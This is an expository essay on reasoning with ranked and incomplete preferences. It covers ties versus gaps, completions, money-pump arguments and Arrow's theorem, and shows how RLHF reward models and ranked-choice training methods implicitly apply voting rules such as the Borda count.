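# Reasoning over ranked and partial preferences in AI agents and social choice

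## Rankings, ties and gaps, and what follows from them

Preference reasoning means working out what does and does not follow from people's stated preferences. It draws on decision theory, which studies how a single agent should choose, and on social choice theory, which studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into a joint decision. It now matters in AI because AI systems learn from people's comparisons, act on people's behalf and help groups reach decisions. The preferences these systems receive are often incomplete.

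Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to book a short holiday in Rome, Vienna, Lisbon or Barcelona. She has said that she prefers Rome to Vienna, Vienna to Lisbon, and Rome to Barcelona, and she has compared nothing else. If Rome is available, the assistant can book it without asking anything more. If Rome sells out, the assistant can set Lisbon aside, because Vienna is still available and she prefers it. But the assistant can't tell from what she has said whether to book Vienna or Barcelona or, if Vienna sells out too, whether to book Lisbon or Barcelona.

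AI systems use preferences in three ways, and all three could apply to this user. Her past choices between suggested itineraries may become training data, typically for a reward model, which gives each possible answer one number. Her three statements are instructions to an agent that spends her money. And if two friends travel with her, the assistant has to reconcile their wishes with hers. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) describes much the same range: alignment and fine-tuning, agents that act for users, and collective decisions on platforms such as Pol.is, which gathers the opinions of large groups. A mistaken inference by this user's assistant affects one holiday, but the same mistake in training data can affect everyone who uses the resulting model.

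### The basic terms

A preference relation records, for each pair of options, whether a person holds one to be at least as good as the other. The usual notation for "x is at least as good as y" is x ≽ y, and everything else follows from it:

- The person strictly prefers x to y, written x ≻ y, if x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not.
- The two options form a tie, written x ~ y, if both x ≽ y and y ≽ x hold.
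- There is a gap between them if the available preferences yield neither a strict preference nor a tie.

A tie is therefore a piece of information about two options, and a gap is the lack of one.

Transitivity is the rule that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. It lets the assistant conclude that the user prefers Rome to Lisbon, a pair she never mentioned. The standard defence of the rule is the money pump, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she prefers. She starts with A, pays to exchange it for C, pays again for B, and pays a third time for A. She now has the stamp she started with and has lost 30 cents. The argument assumes that she will pay at every step whatever has happened before, and a critic can deny this.

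Transitivity is harder to defend for ties. The same encyclopedia entry describes 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so each seems as good as the next, but a person who dislikes sweet coffee clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Most work on ranked preferences still assumes transitivity, because without it very little follows from a few comparisons.

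A complete ranking is a transitive ordering in which every two options are compared, with or without ties. A partial preference is a set of preferences with gaps. One form is the truncated list, in which a person ranks her favourites and stops, as in "Rome, then Vienna". She may have left out Lisbon because she likes it less than the cities she named, refuses to go there, or has not thought about it. Hosseini and colleagues treat an option missing from a list as unranked, so a question about its position has no answer. A more general form is the partial order, a transitive, cycle-free set of strict preferences in which any pair may lack a comparison, including pairs near the top. The holiday-maker's three statements generate a partial order.

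A preference profile consists of the preferences of every member of a group, and an aggregation rule turns a profile into one group choice or ranking. Gaps in an individual's preferences carry over to the group. Suppose that one of the user's friends prefers Lisbon to Barcelona and the other prefers Barcelona to Lisbon. The number of travellers who prefer Lisbon is either one or two, depending on a comparison that the user has not made. The assistant can still say with certainty that the three are not unanimous.

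### What three comparisons settle

The options are Rome (a), Vienna (b), Lisbon (c) and Barcelona (d), and the user has stated a ≻ b, b ≻ c and a ≻ d. A completion of a partial preference is a complete ranking that agrees with every stated comparison. If we ignore ties for now, the first two statements fix the order of a, b and c. Option d could then go in any of four places, but the third statement rules out the place above a. This leaves three of the 24 possible orderings: a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d, a ≻ b ≻ d ≻ c and a ≻ d ≻ b ≻ c.

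| Completion, best to worst | Rome or Lisbon? | Vienna or Barcelona? | Lisbon or Barcelona? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, d, b, c | Rome | Barcelona | Barcelona |
| a, b, d, c | Rome | Vienna | Barcelona |
| a, b, c, d | Rome | Vienna | Lisbon |

A question is determined if the stated preferences fix its answer, and undetermined otherwise. "Does she prefer Rome to Lisbon?" is determined, because the answer is yes in every completion. "Does she prefer Lisbon to Barcelona?" is undetermined, because the answer varies between completions. Allowing ties adds two completions, one in which Barcelona ties with Vienna and one in which it ties with Lisbon, but neither changes which of these questions is determined.

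Listing completions quickly becomes impractical with more options, but one can instead look for a chain of stated preferences that leads from one option to the other. A chain runs from Rome through Vienna to Lisbon, so the comparison between Rome and Lisbon is determined. When no chain runs in either direction, as with Lisbon and Barcelona, at least one completion ranks the first option higher and at least one ranks the second higher.

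Barcelona ranks above Lisbon in two of the three completions without ties. To conclude from this that the user probably prefers Barcelona, an assistant would have to assume that the three completions are equally likely, and the user has said nothing to support that. Including completions with ties lowers the share to three in five, although her preferences have not changed.

Other premises can legitimately settle more questions about what a person prefers. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) gives the example of preferential independence, the assumption that a feature shared by two options does not affect how they compare. On that assumption, a traveller who prefers a cheap hotel outside the centre to an expensive central one in Rome also prefers it in Vienna. The methods reviewed in the paper count one option as necessarily preferred to another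 if it is at least as good in every preference model that fits both the person's statements and the assumption. Whether a question is settled therefore depends on both what the person said and which premises the system may use, and a system that relies on a premise such as independence should state it.

Many decisions need only a small part of a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person who knows she prefers A to B, C, D and E does not have to rank the other four. Similarly, the assistant did not have to rank the other options as long as Rome was available.

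### Telling a tie from a gap

If an assistant finds no preference between Lisbon and Barcelona and records a tie, it is making a substantive claim about the user, which can change the outcome. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017), a study of the platform that then handled admissions to French higher education, gives an example with five options, p, q, r, s and t. The applicant prefers p to q, and r to s to t. One cautious way to sort the options into tiers is to place each one as low as the applicant's statements allow. If p and r are tied, the tiers are p and r at the top, then s, then q and t. If there is a gap between p and r instead, r is alone at the top and p moves down to the same tier as s.

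The small-improvement test separates the two cases. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses Lisbon or Barcelona as an example of a choice that an AI agent might make for someone. Barcelona has Gaudí's architecture and Lisbon is cheaper. Suppose the user prefers neither. If the Lisbon trip then becomes €20 cheaper, she certainly prefers it to the original Lisbon trip. If the original had tied with Barcelona, she would now prefer Lisbon at the lower price over Barcelona. If she doesn't, the two original trips were not tied.

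Let x⁺ be a slightly better version of x. If x ~ y and x⁺ ≻ x, then x⁺ ≻ y, so a person who prefers neither x nor y, and who does not prefer x⁺ to y, has a gap between x and y. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, credits Ronald de Sousa with introducing the argument in 1974 and illustrates it with a choice between careers in law and philosophy, where an extra $1,000 of salary in law does not make it the better career. Chang holds that such options can still be comparable, through a fourth relation that she calls being "on a par". Here they count as a gap, because neither a preference nor a tie holds between them.

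What the test proves depends on transitivity. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) shows that the test is valid exactly when, for the three options in question, "x⁺ is better than x, and x ties with y" implies "x⁺ is better than y". An observer who has only the person's answers cannot be sure that this condition holds. The same answers also fit a person who has no gaps, but for whom both versions of the Lisbon trip tie with Barcelona. She may notice €20 when she compares two otherwise identical trips but give it no weight when she compares two different cities. The test therefore shows only that her preferences are not both complete and transitive.

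The qualification matters in practice because *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), which examines choices under uncertainty, finds departures from completeness and from transitivity together in the same data. Even where transitivity holds, the meaning of a positive result is disputed. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the test does not separate true incomparability from vagueness in the words "better" and "equally good". In either case, an assistant should not treat two trips as interchangeable after a positive result.

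Real ties occur, and ordinary ways of collecting preferences hide them. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, showed 138 laboratory subjects 50 menus of consumer goods and let them choose more than one item from each. Most subjects came close to the textbook model of a person with a complete ranking, and their rankings contained at least one nontrivial tie, typically more than three. If they could have chosen only one item per menu, an analyst could easily have read each of these ties as a strict preference. Choosing two items together does not prove a tie, since a person with a gap might do the same, so Gerasimou compares the whole pattern of a subject's choices with the model.

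A system that stores one number per option cannot distinguish a tie from a gap. Two numbers are either equal or unequal, so every pair of options comes out as a tie or a preference. Wang similarly argues that combining an AI agent's several objectives into one score presupposes complete preferences.

### Where gaps come from

A gap can have two sources. The user may prefer Barcelona to Lisbon but not have said so, perhaps because nobody asked or because she has not yet thought about it enough. Or she may have no preference between them. Cailloux and Destercke call a gap in the observer's information "absence of knowledge" and a gap in the preferences themselves "knowledge of absence".

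The same data support different conclusions depending on whether the user has a complete ranking. Suppose the assistant learns that, among Vienna, Lisbon and Barcelona, she prefers no city to Barcelona. If she has a complete ranking without ties, Barcelona is her favourite of the three. If she may lack some preferences, Barcelona might not be her favourite, because she may have no preference between it and another city. Every completion without ties puts Lisbon and Barcelona in some order, so "she prefers one of them to the other" is true in all of them, but it is false of a user who has no preference between the two. Agreement among completions shows which preferences follow from the known ones by transitivity, but not that the user has a complete ranking.

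The source of a gap also affects what the assistant should do next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps by how they can close. Some can close in only one way, for instance when reflection would uncover a preference the user already had, and in these cases another question is worth asking. Others could close in several ways, so the user's answer may depend on how and when the assistant asks. A few may not close at all, because the user cannot weigh the considerations against each other. The encyclopedia's example is a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

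An observer often cannot tell which of these situations holds. One reason is that people may have to choose before they have made up their minds, which Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls "decisional inescapability". For example, a user who picks Lisbon on a booking form that accepts only one city may prefer Lisbon, may be indifferent, or may have picked something because the form required it. The record is the same in all three cases, and a user's silence is no easier to interpret.

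Asking in different ways gives more information but does not remove the ambiguity. Cailloux and Destercke describe an experiment on two programmes for a polluted beach, one that cleaned it completely for $750,000 a year and one that cleaned part of it for $250,000. Of 104 subjects who chose directly between the two, 48% took the full clean-up. Another 170 subjects instead stated the cost at which the programmes would be equally good, and only 12% gave answers that implied a preference for the full clean-up. Cailloux and Destercke take shifts of this kind as evidence of gaps, which is correct on their definition of preference, since it requires an attraction that stays the same over a reasonable time and under irrelevant changes of presentation. But the same percentages could also come from a stable ranking that one of the two procedures measures badly.

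People may also be unable to tell in their own case. Chang considers the objection that when we compare very different careers, we may just not know which is better. Her reply starts with a simpler choice, between coffee and tea. A person who has tasted both knows which tastes better to her, if anyone does. If she finds neither better, and a slightly more fragrant tea is still no better than the coffee, it is hard to see what fact she could be missing. This reply is persuasive for tastes. Choosing a holiday is somewhere between choosing a drink and choosing a career, because the user can report what appeals to her now but not how much she will enjoy a week in a city she has never seen.

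Experimenters have looked for better evidence of preference gaps than forced choices provide. Some let subjects declare two options incomparable, and others record a gap when a subject pays a small sum to postpone the decision. Paying to postpone is stronger evidence of a gap than not answering, but a person may also pay because she expects to discover a preference she already has.

There are four competing views on what an AI system should do with such preferences. The first is that it should fill the gaps and work from a single complete ranking, estimated from whatever comparisons are available. The second is that developers should choose a voting rule openly, because people disagree and a group has no ranking until some rule produces one. The third is that the system should leave some options unranked and act only on what the stated preferences determine. The work of Hosseini and colleagues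 supports a fourth, more basic view, that a model should first show it can compute with rankings at all, which includes recognising the questions they leave open.

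## The case for filling in one complete ranking

An assistant still has to act when the user has compared only some of her options. If Rome sells out, it can book Vienna, book Barcelona or ask her. But prices can rise while she thinks, and answering many questions might take her as long as booking the trip herself. Comparing every pair in advance is also impractical, since 20 hotels make 190 pairs. Supporters of a complete ranking conclude that a system that has to choose should use its best estimate of what she would say about the pairs she skipped.

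Such estimates matter even more for language models. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that a prompt has an effectively unlimited number of possible answers, and that a small group of people judges only a few of them. What a system learns from those judgements must generalise to new answers, new prompts and people who judged nothing. A function that computes a score for every option from its features can rank answers that appear in no stated comparison, which chaining comparisons together cannot do.

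### From a ranking to numbers

Any complete, transitive ranking of finitely many options has a utility function, a function u with u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. One such function comes from grouping tied options into tiers, numbering the tiers from worst to best, and giving each option its tier's number. Completeness guarantees that any two tiers can be compared, and transitivity guarantees that the order has no cycles. Conversely, assigning a number to each option always yields a complete, transitive ranking, so for a finite set, having such a ranking is equivalent to having a utility function.

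If the holiday-maker ranks Rome first, then Vienna, Barcelona and Lisbon, the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 40, 3, 2 and 1. We can't tell from either set whether she would give up a certain trip to Vienna for a coin flip between Rome and Lisbon. Choices under risk need the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) sets out. Under this theorem, an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. An agent with gaps in its preferences does not satisfy completeness.

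A system that gives each city one number cannot stay neutral by recording every gap as a tie. In the holiday example, the user has a gap between Vienna and Barcelona and another between Lisbon and Barcelona. If both became ties, Vienna and Lisbon would get the same number, but she has said she prefers Vienna to Lisbon. The system therefore has to add at least one preference she never stated.

### Armstrong's synthesis

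In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, published an agenda for doing this deliberately and for a whole person. According to the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode about the agenda, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the AI system does most of the work of inferring what the person prefers, and people supply the assumptions and the procedure for combining the results.

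The system starts with judgements in a person's own mental models that each contrast two situations along one dimension, such as being rich rather than poor. Armstrong calls these "partial preferences", although each is a single comparison with a strength attached, not a set of preferences with gaps. People have only a few in mind at any moment, so the system asks hypothetical questions to bring out more, and these must be short because long questioning can create new preferences. The system then groups similar judgements, extends each group to situations the person never considered, puts the groups on a common scale and computes their weighted sum. Preferences about one's own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous, raise or lower the weights. For the holiday-maker, the sum might combine her views on price, architecture and the sea, and it would rank Lisbon against Barcelona even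 though she never compared them.

Armstrong wants to construct a utility function for people, without claiming that they already have one. His reasons are that utility functions tend to stay stable when an agent modifies itself and that they transfer more easily from one agent or situation to another. He accepts that many details of the construction are open and hopes that they matter little, as long as every version avoids disasters. It is plausible that they matter little for disasters, since a strong and widely held preference against disasters will outweigh other preferences under any reasonable weighting, but the completions largely agree on such questions anyway. The open details can decide the answer when the choice is between Vienna and Barcelona. Armstrong also expects people to object when a machine tells them what they really prefer.

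### How training produces the numbers

Developers already fill in rankings on a large scale, by a simpler method. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model to these picks, then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Annotators usually have to choose one answer or the other, which can make someone with gaps in their preferences look irrational.

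The link between picks and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(y) is the reward of answer y, the model sets the probability that an annotator prefers y to z at

P(y ≻ z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))).

This is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. For a single pair, the best fit makes the predicted probability equal to the observed share p, so the difference is ln(p / (1 − p)). A 50/50 split gives 0, a 75/25 split gives ln 3 (about 1.10), and a 90/10 split gives about 2.20.

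The model fills gaps by adding differences. Suppose that 75% of travellers pick Rome over Vienna and 75% pick Vienna over Lisbon. The difference between Rome and Lisbon is then about 2.20, and the model predicts that 90% would pick Rome over Lisbon, although nobody has compared them. This is useful if the travellers' choices are noisy measurements of quality on one shared scale. Halpern and colleagues note that such methods have worked well on tasks where annotators largely agree. Where annotators hold conflicting views, fitting the model implicitly resolves the conflict, and under idealised conditions this amounts to applying a classical voting rule.

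A reward difference of 0 is harder to interpret. Suppose 100 people choose between Lisbon and Barcelona, and that those with no preference pick at random:

| What the 100 people hold | Expected picks | Fitted difference | Expected picks if Lisbon becomes €20 cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a tie | 50/50 | 0 | Nearly all Lisbon |
| 50 firmly prefer Lisbon, 50 firmly prefer Barcelona | 50/50 | 0 | About 50/50 |
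| Everyone has a gap | 50/50 | 0 | About 50/50 |

The reward model stores the same number for all three groups, although they need different treatment. Either city would suit the first group, any single choice disappoints half of the second, and members of the third might want to think further. Adding a button for "equally good" does not help if the analyst counts each tie as half a pick for each city, a convention Halpern and colleagues mention, because 100 ties also come out as 50/50. If people with a gap tend to pick whichever city the form lists first, the split moves away from 50/50 and the model records a preference that nobody has.

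The last column of the table shows that the model in effect treats a 0 as a tie. Suppose 90% of people pick the cheaper Lisbon trip over the original one. If the original and Barcelona have equal rewards, the model predicts that 90% will also pick the cheaper trip over Barcelona, which is right for the first group but far off for the other two. More data does not fix this. If the developers collect equal numbers of picks for all three pairs from either of those two groups, 90% pick the cheaper Lisbon trip over the original, and the other two pairs split evenly. With the best-fitting rewards, the model predicts that 76% pick the cheaper Lisbon trip over the original, 64% pick it over Barcelona, and 64% pick Barcelona over the original Lisbon trip. All three predictions are wrong because no set of three rewards can reproduce the observed shares.

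These differences matter more once the language model trains on them. In the idealised solution that Halpern and colleagues give, training multiplies the original probability of each answer y by e^(βr(y)), up to a common factor, where β sets how strongly training favours answers with higher r. A difference of 1.10 triples the odds of the better answer when β is 1 and multiplies them by about 243 when β is 5, so a moderate majority can produce a model that almost always gives the same answer. If the difference is 0, this stage of training leaves the odds unchanged, and the model keeps any earlier tendency to favour one answer, which does not come from the annotators' preferences.

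### Learning from more than pairs

Forced pairs also waste information. Tang and Feng (2025) note in *Beyond Pairwise* that the developers of InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, collected rankings of several answers and broke each ranking into all its pairs. Tang and Feng's alternative, Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO), fits the model directly to a choice of the best answer from several, or to a ranked list of the best k. It builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's reward depends on how much more likely the model being trained is to produce it than the original model is. RCPO keeps this definition and replaces the Bradley–Terry formula with one that covers sets of more than two answers.

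One such formula, the multinomial logit, gives each option y a weight of e^r(y), and the option's probability of coming first is its share of the total weight. With two options, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. Suppose the weights of Rome, Vienna, Lisbon and Barcelona are 9, 3, 1 and 1. Rome comes first with probability 9/14, and Vienna then comes first among the remaining three with probability 3/5, so the list "Rome, then Vienna" has a probability of about 39%. The calculation needs no order between Lisbon and Barcelona, which is an advance over asking for a full ranking. But it assumes that both are worse than Vienna, so it suits a person who looked at all four cities and named her top two, but not a truncated list whose missing cities are unranked.

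The second formula, Mallows-RMJ, starts from a complete ranking and ignores the distances between options. The chance that a person picks an option is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of available options ranked above it and φ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how noisy the choices are. If φ is 1/3, the four cities, in ranked order, are chosen with probabilities of 67.5%, 22.5%, 7.5% and 2.5%. In a choice between any two cities, the higher-ranked one wins 75% of the time, however far apart they are in the ranking. Tang and Feng suggest that this makes the method more robust to noise. Because the odds are the same for every pair, the model cannot represent one evenly split pair among several clear ones.

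Tang and Feng tested RCPO on three small open models from 2024 or earlier. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they used sets of up to five answers per prompt. They measured how often GPT-4.1-mini, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answers to reference answers on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions and also reports a win rate corrected for answer length, while Arena-Hard has 500 technical problems.

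| Training method | Feedback | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 24.4% | 24.8% | 23.6% |
| DPO | Pairs | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
| SimPO, a variant of DPO | Pairs | 38.8% | 44.2% | 33.5% |
| DPO | All pairs implied by a top-two list | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% |
| Multinomial logit | Top-two list | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| Mallows-RMJ | Pairs | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
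| Mallows-RMJ | Best of five | 51.2% | 39.2% | 36.3% |
| Mallows-RMJ | Top-two list | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |

The clearest result is that using top-two lists directly worked better than converting them to pairs. From the same lists, the multinomial logit won 47.7% of AlpacaEval comparisons, while DPO on the implied pairs won 38.5%. It is less certain that richer feedback itself helps. Mallows-RMJ reached 48.7% from pairs alone, so most of its lead over DPO came from changing the formula. The multinomial logit did slightly worse on AlpacaEval with top-two lists than with a single best answer. Mallows-RMJ did not gain from longer lists either, winning 53.0% with the top two of five answers, 52.6% with the top three and 51.1% with the top four (a full ranking). These differences are within the margin of error.

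Correcting for length removes most of Mallows-RMJ's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval and puts SimPO first. Results on the other two models were also mixed. On Gemma-2-9B-it, DPO beat Mallows-RMJ on the length-corrected score, 58.0% to 55.6%. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, Mallows-RMJ scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval against 30.1% for SimPO, but SimPO led on Arena-Hard, 19.3% to 16.9%.

The feedback in the experiments came from a reward model that had scored every answer, so a complete ranking existed before training began. The experiments therefore do not test whether filling gaps is justified. Tang and Feng show that a better formula can make better use of a complete ranking. This leaves open how RCPO would treat people who cannot rank the answers, and its objectives have no term for them.

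### The money pump for completeness

A stronger argument than those from convenience and performance is that gaps are a defect in any agent because they expose it to losses. Suppose the user holds a Lisbon booking with a €20 discount (L⁺). She prefers it to the same trip at full price (L), and has a gap between Barcelona (B) and each Lisbon trip. A dealer offers to swap L⁺ for B. She may accept, since she does not prefer L⁺ to B. The dealer then offers to swap B for L, and again she may accept. If she accepts both swaps, she ends up with the same trip she started with but pays €20 more for it.

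A tie between L⁺ and B would have protected her, because B would then be better than L by transitivity and she would refuse the second swap. With a gap between L⁺ and B, we can't infer how B compares with L.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) explains that a money-pump argument must show an agent paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which offers were coming. Advance knowledge matters because losing to a dealer who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrational preferences. Gustafsson defends completeness without relying on the other axioms of expected utility. He then uses completeness in his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity, so those arguments depend on his money pump for completeness.

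Thornley replies that the user's preferences allow the losing sequence but do not require it. Unlike the stamp collector with circular preferences, who preferred what she received in every trade, the holiday-maker has no preference in favour of either swap. She can avoid the loss with a simple policy of never choosing an option that she likes less than one she has already turned down. Under this policy, once she has given up L⁺ for B, she refuses L and keeps B. She is no worse off by her own standards, because she does not prefer L to B.

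Thornley argues that the policy blocks every money pump for completeness and never makes the agent act against a preference. The proof assumes that strict preferences are transitive, that the agent knows what offers are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down x and now has to choose between y and z. The policy rules out y because y is worse than x. This would force the agent to act against a preference only if z were worse than y. But then z would also be worse than x, so an agent that looked ahead would have taken x.

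Given these assumptions, the reply succeeds, so the money pump does not show that an agent with gaps in its preferences must lose money. Gustafsson rejects one well-known escape from money pumps, making a plan and sticking to it resolutely. Thornley's policy resembles such a plan, but it only selects among options that the agent's preferences already permit. The policy does require memory, because what an agent turned down earlier can affect its choice now, even when its preferences and the offers are the same. An assistant that starts each session without a record of refused options could therefore still lose money across sessions.

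Thornley also rejects the argument that an agent has to choose something and so must have a preference or a tie, because an agent with a gap can pick arbitrarily.

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences would do better to remove them. In their example, two friends, John and David, share a pizza and change its topping only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least and David likes it most, so the pair has a gap between anchovy and each of the other toppings. John would refuse a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David would refuse a change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, even though both would prefer the result.

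The friends can fix this with a contract in which each agrees to give up his veto with some probability. Suppose that, over 100 pizzas, John's concession would turn 20 mushroom pizzas into anchovy and David's would turn 40 anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. If a coin flip decides whether David's concession applies, each concession changes 20 pizzas on average. The friends then get, on average, 20 fewer mushroom pizzas, 20 more pepperoni, and the same number of anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with such gaps in their preferences have a reason to fill them, and that the process ends only when the agents behave like a single utility maximiser.

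The contract helps the friends as described, but the benefit depends on how they make decisions. They judge each trade in isolation but plan ahead when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this tension and suggest that a designer or a training process could do the planning instead; they also assume that both friends expect the same offers. Friends who plan ahead while trading have less need of a contract. If they can see that accepting anchovy will lead to an offer of pepperoni, they can accept it for that reason without changing their preferences. The argument is therefore strongest for short-sighted systems whose designers can forecast the offers.

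*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) presents theorems in support of the claim that agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid any strategy that is worse by their own standards than another available one. In discussion of the paper, a critic objected that the proposal still has agents complete their preferences, just at the very beginning. The objection also applies to Thornley's policy. After the user has given up L⁺ for B, she refuses L just as she would if she preferred Barcelona, and over many trades such restrictions could leave her with few options. But her own choices determine which restrictions she faces, and she could have kept L⁺ instead.

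Even if a money pump did prove that gaps are irrational, that would only be a reason for the user to adopt some complete ranking. She is safe from the dealer whether she ranks Barcelona above both Lisbon trips, below both or between them, so the argument would give the assistant no reason to think that any particular ranking is hers.

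## The case for choosing a voting rule openly

Three friends planning a trip may each rank every city and still disagree, so the group has no ranking until some procedure produces one. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that AI developers should choose this procedure deliberately, using social choice theory. In their view, RLHF already combines conflicting preferences when it fits one reward to many people's comparisons, but in an opaque or flawed way.

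Halpern and colleagues take a similar view of cases where annotators hold conflicting values. If annotators disagree about how bluntly a chatbot should talk about religion, the developer has used a voting rule even if they never chose one.

Conitzer and colleagues expect three benefits from an explicit choice of voting rule. The system would be fairer because more people's views would count, it would be more accurate on factual questions because a diverse group overlooks less, and the public would accept it more readily. Research on voting about facts gives the claim about accuracy some support. The other two claims are plausible, but Conitzer and colleagues do not test them on AI systems.

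### One set of votes, several winners

The choice of rule matters because sensible rules disagree. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

With three options, the Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff first removes the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares each pair of options by majority vote and drops the narrowest result if the results conflict, which puts B first.

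Most voters prefer A to B (12 to 11), most prefer B to C (13 to 10), and most prefer C to A (15 to 8). This is a Condorcet cycle, in which the majority's preferences are cyclic even though every voter's ranking is transitive. In the simplest case, three equal groups rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, so each majority is two thirds.

No reward model can reproduce a cycle, because it scores answers with numbers, which always give a transitive ranking. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that even with three annotators, the probability of a cycle somewhere among the answers approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. Such a cycle may involve only mediocre answers, in which case it does not affect which answer should win.

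### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule avoids every problem of this kind. He considered rules that take a ranking from each voter and return a group preference over three or more options, and he set four conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The group preference is complete and transitive.
- If every voter prefers x to y, so does the group.
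- The group's preference between x and y depends only on how the voters rank x against y. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Only dictatorships meet all four conditions. In a dictatorship, the group always follows the same voter's strict preferences. Majority voting on each pair violates the second condition because it can produce cycles. The Borda count violates the fourth because the points for x and y depend on where voters place the other options.

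*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies this theorem and a related one by Amartya Sen to RLHF. Sen proved that no rule can accept every combination of preferences, respect unanimous ones, and give at least two people the final say over some matter of their own.

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, call it naive to infer from these theorems that democracy based on direct public input is untenable, since the properties worth having depend on the decision at hand. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the general lesson of later research is to relax independence, which leaves many usable rules. Each of these rules still lacks some desirable property, so a developer who picks one makes a value judgement.

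### The rule inside reward training

Standard reward training also gives up independence, because under ideal conditions a reward model that uses the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by their Borda scores. The conditions are that developers know what share of people prefers each answer in every pair, that all pairs count equally, and that each answer can receive any reward, whatever the others receive.

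Let P(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z, and let σ be the logistic function, so that the model predicts a share of σ(r(y) − r(z)). Halpern and colleagues give a proof that goes as follows:

1. For one pair, training minimises −P(y, z) ln σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(z, y) ln σ(r(z) − r(y)). As r(y) increases, this quantity changes at the rate σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z), which is the predicted share minus the actual share.
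2. At the best fit, no small change in r(y) reduces the total over all pairs. The differences for y therefore add up to zero, and the sum of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all other answers z equals the sum of P(y, z).
3. The sum of P(y, z) is y's Borda score divided by the number of voters, because each voter gives y one point for every answer ranked below it.
4. Let f(t) be the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all answers z, including y itself, which contributes σ(0) = ½ when t = r(y). Then f(r(y)) equals y's Borda score per voter plus ½. Since f rises with t, the answer with the higher Borda score always has the higher reward.

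Ernst Zermelo published the equation in step 2 in a 1929 paper on tournament results, many decades before RLHF. Several authors rediscovered it before others restated the ranking result for language models. DPO does not avoid the issue. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that its implicit reward comes with no theory of whose preferences count.

### Fifty-one against forty-nine

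Suppose 100 people judge three answers to a prompt. Fifty-one rank them A, B, C, and the other 49 rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, so it wins both its majority contests. But the Borda scores are 102 for A (51 × 2), 149 for B (51 × 1 + 49 × 2) and 49 for C (49 × 1). Ideal reward training therefore ranks B first.

| Pair | Actual share | Share the best-fitting rewards predict |
|---|---|---|
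| A over B | 51% | 33% |
| A over C | 51% | 69% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, but each answer's predicted shares add up to the right total, as step 2 of the proof requires. For example, A's two actual shares add up to 102%, and so do its two predicted shares. The best-fitting reward for B is about 0.71 higher than the one for A. If the later training stage uses β = 5, it multiplies the odds of B against A by about 35, although most people prefer A.

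Without C in the sample, A would beat B by 51 to 49. Nobody would pick C, since everyone prefers B to it, yet including it makes B win. The result also depends on how often developers sample each answer. If they sample A and B equally often, B gets the higher reward once C makes up more than 2% of the sample.

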